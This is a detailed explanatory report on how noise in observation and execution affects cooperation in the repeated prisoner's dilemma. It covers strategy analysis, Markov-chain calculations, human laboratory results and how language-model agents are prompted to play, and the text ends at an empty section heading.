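# Language-model agents in repeated social dilemmas with noisy observation

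## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ways observation can fail

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays a player more whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. The game began as an experiment in early 1950, when Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners and sentences to illustrate the game for an audience of psychologists.

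Researchers have since studied how students, computer programs and, in the last few years, language models play the repeated game. In the game's simplest form, each player sees exactly what the other did in every round. People outside the laboratory often see less than that, as do programs that interact through logs, messages and tools.

### One round, and many

These are the payoffs in points, with the player's own first and the other player's second:

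| | Other cooperates (C) | Other defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects (D) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. So in a single round, a player who cares only about points defects, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. The payoffs also meet a further condition, that two players earn more by both cooperating (6 points a round between them) than by taking turns exploiting each other (5 points).

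When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defection in one round can bring a defection in return in the next. Whether this threat is strong enough to sustain cooperation depends on δ, the probability that another round follows the present one. Suppose both players follow Grim, a rule under which they cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is at least 1/2. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general condition as δ ≥ g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator once the payoffs have been rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection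 0. Here g is 1, which gives the same threshold of 1/2.

This works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then brings no later benefit, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore usually end the game at random. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, set the probability of continuing, δ, at 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead report the probability of stopping, w, which is 1 − δ.

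A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

### The named strategies

A memory-one strategy sets the probability of cooperating based only on the outcome of the previous round, so each strategy fits in one row of the table below. The table uses the same definitions as Pal and colleagues. CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected, and DC means the reverse.

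| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C with probability q | C | C with probability q |
| Grim (memory-one form) | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

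Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0, so it returns to cooperation after both players defect. Forgiver differs from tit-for-tat only in the last cell. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it needs two rounds of memory and has no row here.

These rules deter defection to different degrees. Against tit-for-tat, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is more profitable than constant cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, when the player earns 1 instead of 3. With these payoffs, defecting is therefore slightly more profitable if there is any chance that the game will end before the next round.

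### One misfire in six rounds

Suppose players A and B use the same strategy. In round 2, A intends to cooperate but defects by mistake, and both players see the defection. No other errors occur. Each cell gives A's move, then B's.

| Both players use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 18, 13 |
| Grim (memory-one form) | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 12, 7 |
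| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 18, 13 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 20, 15 |

*Retaliation* is a defection in response to a defection, such as B's move in round 3 under tit-for-tat. *Leniency* means not retaliating immediately after a first defection. Under tit-for-two-tats, for example, B keeps cooperating after the misfire, so no cycle of retaliation begins. *Forgiveness* means returning to cooperation after having retaliated. Grim is neither lenient nor forgiving. Win-stay, lose-shift is forgiving but not lenient, since B retaliates in round 3 and both players return to cooperation in round 4.

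Under tit-for-tat, B retaliates in round 3 and cooperates again in round 4, as the rule requires. But A defects in round 4 in response to B's retaliation, and the two keep punishing each other in turn until another error stops them. Two Forgivers would produce the same row, since they never reach the mutual defection that sets their rule apart from tit-for-tat. Over six rounds the tit-for-tat pair earns as much as the win-stay, lose-shift pair, but from round 7 it falls behind by one point per round.

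In generous tit-for-tat, a player who has just suffered a defection cooperates anyway with probability q. During a cycle of alternating retaliation, one player is in this position every round, so each round has probability q of ending the cycle. If q is 1/3, the chance that the cycle is still running in round 6 is about 20%.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, define forgiving more broadly, as a propensity to cooperate again after an opponent's defection, whether or not the player punished it first. Their measure therefore includes some of what this report calls leniency.

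### How the information fails

The misfire in the example is an *execution error*: a player intends one action, the game carries out the other, and both players see the action carried out. Fudenberg and colleagues produced such errors in the laboratory by having a computer reverse each intended move with a fixed probability, 1/8 in their main conditions. Subjects knew that probability and learned when their own move had been reversed, but never learned what the other player had intended. A friend who promised to help with a house move and wakes up ill has made an execution error, as has a software agent that agrees to send another agent a file and whose upload then times out. Some models allow errors in only one direction. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), intended help sometimes fails, for instance because resources run out, while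 an intended refusal always goes through.

In an *observation error*, a player's action goes through as intended but another player sees it wrongly. For example, one agent may run an automatic checker over another's work, and the checker may flag sound code as broken. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, model this by hiding the other player's action. Each player receives only a good or bad signal, and noise can corrupt one player's signal or both. A player's points depend on their own move and the signal they receive, not on what the other player actually did. This matters for experiments because a score based on the real moves can reveal them. With the payoffs above, a cooperator who receives 3 points knows that the other player cooperated, even if the reported move is defection.

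An observation error also leaves the players with two different histories. If A cooperates in round 2 of the example but B sees a defection, the moves under tit-for-tat are the same as before from round 3 onwards. However, B believes A defected first, while A, who saw nothing wrong in round 2, believes B did. Win-stay, lose-shift needs one more round to recover than before. B defects alone in round 3, both defect in round 4, and cooperation returns in round 5.

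Players who see only a signal of what the others did are playing under *imperfect monitoring*, and it matters a great deal whether they all see the same signal. If they do, monitoring is *public*. Firms in a cartel can all see the market price fall, though none can tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell. Agents that all read one job log with an occasional wrong entry are in the same position. Monitoring is *private* if each player has a separate signal. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider secret price cuts, where a firm cannot observe its rivals' discounts and sees only its own sales. Similarly, each software agent might see only the replies from its own tools.

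Cooperation is harder to sustain when signals are private, and Aoyagi and colleagues explain why. Suppose a player is confident that the other is cooperating and would punish any bad signal at once. If the player then receives a bad signal, it is probably noise, and the other player does not know about it. Defecting in response would probably give the other a bad signal and start a punishment, so the player does best to ignore the signal. But if players ignore bad signals, nothing deters a real defection. In theory, players can solve this by randomising, with leniency and forgiveness finely adjusted so that each has reason both to cooperate after a good signal and to defect after a bad one. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of common information. Communication can supply some of that information, and Kandori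 and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players voluntarily tell one another what they observed.

How much noise cooperation can withstand also depends on how patient the players are. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on how heavily they discount the future, how precise the monitoring is, and how much payoffs vary while everyone keeps to the agreement.

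Accurate information can arrive late, as when an agent learns what its partner did only from a nightly report. This *delay* weakens the threat of punishment. If a defection becomes visible one round later than usual, a defector facing Grim collects 5 points twice before the punishment begins, and the δ needed to deter defection rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

A player may also have only a *truncated or summarised history*, like a new account manager who inherits a client with a page of notes. Software agents face the same limit because a language model can take in only so much text at once. When the text grows too long, Google's developer guide *Manage application history* recommends keeping fewer recent turns or shortening the summary. If this removes the defection that started a run of mutual punishment, the remaining history doesn't show who started it.

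Finally, a player may know the other's *conduct only by report*, as when a landlord calls a tenant's previous landlord or an agent buying a service consults other agents' ratings. Biologists call cooperation based on such reports indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping one person comes from someone else. Relying on reports adds another source of error, since a witness can see an act correctly and still misjudge it.

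### How a language model plays

To have a language model play the game, an experimenter writes the rules, the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds into a text prompt, and the model replies with a move in text. Pal and colleagues label the moves L and R so that the names don't reveal which one is cooperation and which is defection. Their prompt for live games lists both players' moves and points in every past round and ends with a request for a single character. A small program reads that character, calculates the points, adds the round to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round.

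The model usually retains no information between those calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its developer interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation every time. A *model instance* is one running copy of a model with its own prompt and history. In *self-play*, two instances of the same model play each other.

The record in the prompt is therefore all an instance knows about its opponent. An experimenter can produce any of the failures above by editing that record to show a move the other player did not make, omit the latest round, or keep only the last ten rounds, or by replacing the whole record with a summary. A model can also misread a correct record, which is itself an observation error. Fontana and colleagues tested for this by asking their models questions about the game log, such as which action a player took in round 5.

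A model can also give different moves in response to the same prompt, depending partly on a setting called temperature. This variation is part of the model's strategy, expressed as a probability of cooperating, which researchers estimate by repeating the prompt many times. It is not an execution error, because the game carries out the move the model gave.

### Three experimental designs

In the simplest design, live play, the model picks each move as the game unfolds. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. They showed each model a window of recent rounds and ran every game 100 times. Although the opponents were random, the games had no errors of execution or observation. Live play shows what a model does with a real, growing history, but only in the situations that happen to arise. When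 Pal and colleagues let five models from 2024 and 2025 play one another for "at least 10 rounds", every game was cooperative throughout, so the games couldn't show how the models respond to defection. Noise helps because, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, errors lead players into more situations and so make their strategies easier to distinguish.

Another design gives the model a hypothetical history. The prompt can state that a defection occurred, so the experimenter need not wait for one. Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier turns in a conversation need not have come from the model. Pal and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B for a move in five situations (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of a previous round), fifty times each. The five frequencies make up a memory-one strategy, which can be used to calculate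 results such as how the strategy would fare against opponents the model never played. Extending the memory to two rounds takes 21 situations. The prompts mentioned no errors, so any claim about noise based on these frequencies is an inference. It also assumes that a model shown one past round would act the same way if shown forty.

In the remaining design, the model writes a strategy in advance, which then runs as code. Pal and colleagues describe how Willis and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They prompted the models to take an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude, collected strategies in ordinary language, and had the model turn each one into a Python function. The functions then played in tournaments. Because running the code takes little compute, an experimenter can reverse moves at random over thousands of rounds and directly measure how a strategy performs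 under noise. However, the model makes no decisions during the game, so a strategy that handles errors badly will keep doing so until the last round, whereas a model choosing move by move might have noticed that something was wrong.

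## What errors do to simple strategies

The six-round example contained a single misfire. When misfires recur, a new one can happen before the players have recovered from the last, so the useful measure is how often they still cooperate. For memory-one strategies, we can calculate this directly. The figures in this section are calculated at a stated error rate and do not come from language models.

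### Misfires as a Markov chain

Two memory-one players each base their next move only on the last outcome, so the game moves between CC, CD, DC and DD as a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities. Suppose errors flip each player's intended move independently with probability ε. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This probability is 1 − ε for a player who always intends to cooperate and ε for one who always intends to defect.

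These are the probabilities for two tit-for-tat players when ε is 0.1:

| Last round | Next CC | Next CD | Next DC | Next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CD | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DC | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| DD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

After CD, for example, the first player intends to defect and the second to cooperate. Both moves are carried out as intended 81% of the time, which produces DC.

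The columns add up to 1, as the rows do, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. The chain settles into this state from any starting point. The players then cooperate half the time, and each earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round. The same holds at any error rate ε above zero, because the long-run share of cooperative moves, x, satisfies x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x), and the only solution is 1/2. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance.

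Without errors, two tit-for-tat players stay in whichever pattern they start in, whether mutual cooperation, mutual defection or alternating retaliation. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) reports that most pairs of memory-one strategies have a single long-run distribution. Two error-free tit-for-tat players are an exception, but even a tiny error rate ε makes every transition possible and so gives them a single long-run distribution too.

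A low error rate delays the decline. In round n, the pair cooperates with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2. With errors in 1% of moves, this probability is 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. With errors in 10% of moves, it is 55% by round 10. A ten-round game with rare errors would therefore hardly reveal the weakness.

It also matters which moves can fail. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, considers the case where intended cooperation can fail but intended defection cannot. Two tit-for-tat players then end up defecting on each other permanently, because no error can turn a defection back into cooperation.

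### Strategies that use both players' moves

Memory-one Grim cooperates only after mutual cooperation (CC). Two Grim players always intend the same move, since they see the same outcome and apply the same rule. Mutual cooperation continues only if errors flip neither move, and it resumes only if errors flip both in the same round. If x is the share of rounds spent in CC, then x = x(1 − ε)² + (1 − x)ε², which gives x = ε/2. At ε = 0.1, a spell of mutual cooperation lasts about five rounds on average, and the wait for the next one averages 100 rounds. At ε = 0.01, the spells last about 50 rounds, but the waits average 10,000. Fewer errors therefore reduce the overall share of mutual cooperation, because the players can return to it only through simultaneous errors.

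Two win-stay, lose-shift players also intend the same move in each round, and after a mismatch (CD or DC) both intend to defect. A mismatch occurs when exactly one of the two moves misfires, which happens in 2ε(1 − ε) of rounds, or 18% at ε = 0.1. The pair then normally returns to mutual cooperation after a round of mutual defection, as in the six-round example. At this error rate, they spend 67% of rounds in mutual cooperation and 15% in mutual defection.

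Forgiver, the strategy that Pal and colleagues elicited from Claude Sonnet 4, does badly against itself. After a round in which their moves match, two Forgivers both intend to cooperate, and their next moves differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). After a mismatch, one intends to defect and the other to cooperate, and their next moves match with the same probability. Because the two probabilities are equal, the players spend half their rounds in mismatches, however rare errors are, and each earns 2.75 − ε points a round.

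### How much generosity

With errors, generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability q, cooperates with probability 1 − ε after a cooperation and ε + q(1 − 2ε) after a defection. Sigmund's formula for two copies of such a strategy then gives the long-run share of cooperative moves:

(ε + q(1 − 2ε)) / (2ε + q(1 − 2ε))

When q is 0, the share is 50%, the same as for tit-for-tat. When q is 1/3 and ε is 0.1, it is 79%. For any fixed q above zero, the share approaches 100% as errors become rarer, so a little generosity prevents the collapse that occurs with tit-for-tat.

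More generosity increases cooperation between two generous tit-for-tat players, but it also makes defecting against them more rewarding. If there are no errors and the game has no foreseeable end, the usual value of q, 1/3, is the highest that still deters a single defection. A player who defects once against generous tit-for-tat earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the player then cooperates again, the partner cooperates with probability q, so the player earns 3q on average in that round instead of 3, a loss of 3(1 − q). Defecting once therefore gains nothing overall if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, which means q is at most 1/3. Sigmund's condition for when more cooperative strategies can spread through a population gives the same value. Defecting in every round is easier to deter because it earns 1 + 4q a round on average, which is less than 3 as long as q is below 1/2.

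If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the loss counts for less, and the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). The limit is 0.24 at δ = 7/8 and zero at δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which plain tit-for-tat deters defection.

Errors also lower the limit on q. At ε = 0.1, defecting against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time gains 1.9 points on average. But it reduces the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.8(1 − q), and the partner's cooperation is worth 3.1 points to a player who intends to cooperate. The loss is therefore 2.48(1 − q) points, which is at least as large as the gain only if q is at most about 0.23. With q at 1/3, a player who always chooses the opposite of their own last move earns 2.82 points a round, more than the 2.74 that each of two generous players earns. Reducing q to 0.23 lowers each generous player's earnings by about 0.07 points a round.

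The best level of generosity therefore depends on what it has to achieve. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) studies a different disturbance, crosstalk, in which a player's experience with one partner affects how they treat another. Without crosstalk, the level of generosity that gives cooperators the largest advantage over a lone defector is zero, which is tit-for-tat. This level rises as crosstalk increases and then falls again, because a population with too much noise and too much forgiveness is easy to exploit. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* finds from computer tournaments that strategies should be more generous when moves are noisy and less generous when the game can end at random.

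Tit-for-two-tats is tolerant without using chance, but a player who defects every other round never triggers its punishment. That player alternates between earning 5 and 3 points, an average of 4 a round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem by forgiving unpredictably.

### Payoffs, and who can exploit them

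The table gives long-run averages per round in a game without a foreseeable end. The last column shows what a player who always intends to defect earns against each strategy. That player's moves are also subject to error.

| Strategy | Cooperative moves in self-play, ε = 0.1 | Payoff in self-play, ε = 0.1 | Payoff in self-play, ε = 0.01 | Always-defector's payoff against it, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
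| Always cooperate | 90% | 2.89 | 2.99 | 4.41 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 79% | 2.74 | 2.97 | 2.54 |
| Forgiver | 70% | 2.65 | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 76% | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| Grim (memory-one form) | 14% | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| Always defect | 10% | 1.29 | 1.03 | 1.29 |

Two unconditional cooperators do best because they never retaliate, so each misfire affects only one round. But an always-defector earns 4.41 against one of them, far more than the 2.89 a cooperator earns with another cooperator, and leaves the cooperator with 0.41. Such a pair is stable only if nobody can enter the game or change strategy. At these payoffs, an always-defector can also profit from playing against Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift. It cannot profit from generous tit-for-tat, though the alternating player described above can.

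Simulations of changing populations show the same tension. Sigmund describes one that starts with many randomly chosen strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. Players copy those who earn more. Strategies close to always defect take over early, but a strategy close to tit-for-tat often displaces them. This allows generous tit-for-tat, which is more forgiving and could not have beaten the defectors at the start, to take over in turn.

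### When the players' records differ

In all of these calculations, both players see the moves actually made. When each player can misread the other's move, their records diverge. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) models this with one probability that a particular player alone misreads and another that both do. If those are 5% and 1%, both players see mutual cooperation correctly in 89% of the rounds where it occurs, and exactly one player records a defection in 10%.

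Replacing misfires with misreadings does not change the average payoffs of some strategies. A tit-for-tat player who misreads a move then does the opposite of what the strategy requires, just as if its next move had misfired. The same is true of win-stay, lose-shift. If each player independently misreads 10% of moves and every move goes through as intended, both strategies produce the same Markov chains as before, and the payoffs remain 2.25 for tit-for-tat and 2.60 for win-stay, lose-shift. Generous tit-for-tat improves to 2.84 because it sometimes cooperates even after misreading cooperation as defection. Grim does worse. Once both players have defected, each keeps defecting because of their own last move, so no misreading can restart cooperation.

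The larger problem is with strategies that require players to agree on who defected first. Contrite tit-for-tat is one remedy for mistaken defections that both players see. Under this rule, a player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates once while A cooperates, and both cooperate again in the following round. Suppose instead that A cooperates but B misreads it as a defection. B retaliates, believing the punishment is deserved, but A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Each player is following the rule correctly and expects the other to accept the punishment.

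If a player observes every move perfectly, tit-for-tat guarantees them the same long-run average payoff as their opponent. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this guarantee generally fails when there are observation errors. For example, each time a tit-for-tat player misreads an always-defector's move as cooperation, they cooperate in the next round and get 0 points while the defector gets 5.

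Noise makes cooperation harder even when both players see the same signal. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, calculates an example where each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Both players then see a signal that is either good or bad. It is good with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after one defection and 1/4 after two. If players choose their moves from the history of signals, without randomising individually, only mutual defection is sustainable when δ is 0.8 or lower. With perfect observation, Grim would sustain cooperation at any δ of 1/3 or higher.

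Private signals create a more basic problem. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high δ, so players don't need to know its exact value. In the prisoner's dilemma with private signals that are independent of each other, the only outcome such strategies support is defection in every round. A player's own signals contain no information about what the other player saw, so the player can't tell whether the other is about to punish or reward. Cooperation therefore depends on the finely adjusted randomising that Aoyagi and colleagues describe, which has to change with δ. With perfect observation, the threat of punishment can make cooperation strictly better at all high values of δ. The result doesn't rule out cooperation between players who know δ exactly, but real players rarely know it.

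### Punishing only when evidence has accumulated

Players can count defections and punish only when there are too many to be likely by chance, rather than responding to each one. Suppose that 10% of moves come out as the opposite of what was intended, and a player reviews the partner's record every 20 rounds. An honest partner, who always intends to cooperate, defects twice on average. If the player punishes at six or more defections, they punish an honest partner in about 1% of reviews. A partner who intends to defect a quarter of the time defects six times on average, and the player catches them in 58% of reviews. Lowering the threshold to four raises that to 89%, but the player then punishes an honest partner in 13% of reviews. Reviewing more rounds at a time would reduce both false punishments and missed defectors, but it would also give a partner who defects on purpose longer to profit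 before the review.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into strategies for repeated games. Players agree on a probability for each action but see only the actions that result. The paper's examples include financial auditing and anti-doping tests in sport. All players run the same statistical test on the public record, and if anyone fails, all of them switch permanently to punishment. A partner whose cooperative moves turn into defections at a known rate poses the same statistical problem, since an honest player's record should show defections at that rate.

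In one version, the players test after every round whether their partner is keeping to the agreement. They multiply ratios, one for each move so far. Each ratio is the move's probability, estimated from the partner's earlier record, divided by its probability under the agreement. If the partner keeps to the agreement, the product tends to stay low. Punishment starts when the product reaches the number of players divided by the accepted risk of ever punishing wrongly. For two players who accept a 5% risk, the threshold is 40.

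Suppose the agreement allows defections in 10% of rounds. If a new partner defects in every round, the product goes from 5 to 33 to 250, and punishment begins after the third defection. One defection after ten cooperative rounds leaves the product at about 0.2. If a partner defects in 20% of rounds, the product takes roughly 140 rounds to reach 40. The longer detection takes, the more patient the players must be for the threat of punishment to work.

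This version keeps the chance of ever punishing wrongly below the chosen limit, however long the game lasts. Its guarantee against cheating is weaker, because the proof covers only partners who deviate by using the same probabilities in every round. A partner can build up a good record and then exploit it. After 100 rounds with exactly ten defections, a partner could defect 14 times in a row before the product reached 40.

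The other version divides the game into batches and tests each one separately, so a player's earlier record cannot hide later deviations. It deters every kind of deviation, and players have reason to follow it after nearly any history likely to arise. But every batch carries some risk of a false alarm, and Capitaine and colleagues prove that wrongful punishment is certain to happen eventually if the agreed behaviour involves some randomness and the test is not too lax. With long enough batches, this punishment usually comes late enough to have little effect on payoffs.

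Those batches can be very long. For two players with two actions each and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the paper's guarantee of an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 1.1 million rounds per batch. Shorter batches may work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The proofs also require everyone to see the same record, and Capitaine and colleagues leave private signals to future work. If each player tested their own record, one could begin a permanent punishment while the other still saw nothing wrong.

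## How people play when moves can misfire

We need to know how people play a game before we can call a language model forgiving or harsh in it. The main evidence on misfires comes from Fudenberg and colleagues. Between September 2009 and October 2010, they paid 384 volunteers at Harvard to play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer, with a new partner for each game. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants played eight to eleven games on average.

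Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Defecting cost nothing and gave nothing. All four treatments had an error rate of 1/8. Two more groups played with the ratio of 4, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors.

Subjects saw the moves labelled A and B. They knew the error rate but never learned whether the computer had reversed a partner's move, so they knew that any defection against them might be an accident.

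These are the results for each subject's last four games:

| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Cooperative moves, all rounds | Cooperated right after partner's first defection | Cooperated again after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

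The fourth column measures leniency in rounds where both players had always cooperated until one of them defected in the previous round. The last column measures forgiveness among players who began by cooperating, suffered a defection and had just defected themselves. The paper's figure for leniency at the ratio of 1.5 is 17% in the text and 29% in a table.

At 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium. In the treatments with errors that support cooperation, subjects cooperated in 63–77% of rounds right after a partner's first defection, against 13–42% in games without errors. The 13–42% range combines the no-error group with data from two earlier experiments, which had different payoffs and shorter games. The last three rows are easier to compare because only the error rate changes. The rise from 42% to 77% is clear, but the rise from 42% to 66% just misses the usual threshold for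 statistical significance (p = 0.052). Subjects were also somewhat more lenient with rare errors than with frequent ones, which Fudenberg and colleagues call surprising and do not explain.

### Which strategies people used, and what they earned

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies produced these choices. They found the mixture of 20 candidate strategies that made the recorded choices most likely. The method assumes that each subject follows one strategy and occasionally slips when choosing a move, in addition to the computer's reversals. At the ratio of 4 with 1/8 errors, the estimated slip rate is about 9%.

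In that treatment, 23% of subjects always defected and 20% played tit-for-two-tats. Another 12% waited for two defections in a row and then punished twice, and 11% played a version of Grim that waits for three consecutive rounds containing a defection. Only 7% played plain tit-for-tat. The estimated share using win-stay, lose-shift was zero. About two-thirds of subjects in the noisy games used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with about a quarter in games without errors.

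Most of this leniency came from strategies with longer memory, and little of it from generous tit-for-tat, the strategy theorists propose for handling misfires. The standard estimation method would misclassify generous tit-for-tat as tit-for-three-tats, so Fudenberg and colleagues extended the method to cover strategies that use chance.

The estimated shares also show why patience makes sense. Suppose that 23% of partners always defect and the rest intend to cooperate until someone defects. With an error rate of 1/8 and no other slips, a defection in round 1 is an accident about 32% of the time. If the partner cooperated in round 1 and defects in round 2, the chance that the defection was an accident is about 77%, because few constant defectors would have cooperated by mistake in round 1.

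Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each strategy against the estimated mixture of opponents. At the ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy in use, 29.7 points a game. Tit-for-tat earned 29.0, Grim 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Tit-for-tat did well because the games lasted only about eight rounds and few opponents also played it. At the ratio of 1.5, constant defection earned the most. The subjects' actual earnings followed the same pattern. Those whose play best fitted constant defection earned about 0.9 points a round less than the others at the ratio of 4, and about 0.1 more at 1.5.

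Lenient partners could be exploited, but hardly anyone tried. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy at the ratio of 4. At the ratio of 2, the best strategy of this kind would have earned about 5% more.

Subjects in this experiment do not seem to have been lenient out of kindness. At the end of each session, they divided money with a stranger, and the amount they gave did not predict how lenient they had been.

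### When the signal is wrong

Aoyagi and colleagues added noise to what players saw, not to the moves themselves. Their 206 subjects at New York University played games that continued with probability 0.9. In one treatment, each player saw the other's actual move. In the other two, a signal of each move was wrong 10% of the time, and the signals were public in one and private in the other. All three treatments had the same expected payoffs, whereas the errors in the Harvard experiment also reduced the value of cooperation.

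In the last four games, subjects cooperated in 46% of rounds with perfect monitoring, 58% with public signals and 46% with private signals. In theory, cooperation is hardest with private signals, but subjects cooperated as often with them as with perfect monitoring.

The next table shows how often subjects cooperated, given their own last move and the last signal they saw. These memory-one frequencies are the same kind that Pal and colleagues elicited from language models.

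| Own last move, signal of partner's move | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, saw cooperation | 94.6% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Cooperated, saw defection | 41.4% | 55.3% | 46.9% |
| Defected, saw cooperation | 22.3% | 47.0% | 35.1% |
| Defected, saw defection | 11.4% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

Memory-one frequencies do not capture all of subjects' behavior. Under private signals, an estimated 20% of subjects kept a running score. It started at zero, rose by one after a good signal and fell by one after a bad one, and stayed between −2 and 2. These subjects cooperated as long as the score was not negative, a simple way of punishing only once evidence has built up. The estimate is 11% for public signals and zero for perfect monitoring. Lenient strategies made up 33% under perfect monitoring and 51% under private signals, although the difference is not statistically significant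 (p = 0.13). Forgiving strategies made up about the same share in both, 46% and 45%. In the 2019 published version, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from noise to joint earnings.

People also depart from theory in how strongly they react to signals. In one family of equilibria, each player sets their probability of cooperating so that the other does equally well by cooperating or defecting. Noise weakens the link between a defection and its punishment, so players have to react more strongly to each signal to keep the other's payoffs equal. With the payoffs in this experiment, the chance of cooperating should be 29 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one under perfect monitoring, and 37 points higher when 10% of signals are wrong. The observed differences were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 with noisy public signals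 and 30 with noisy private ones. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Matsushima and Toyama had already found that people react less to noisier private signals.

Weaker reactions do not necessarily mean lower earnings. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2008), an earlier experiment with public signals, found that subjects earned less as noise increased. Their earnings were below the theoretical maximum when noise was low but above it when noise was high.

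### Guessing moves from noisy payoffs

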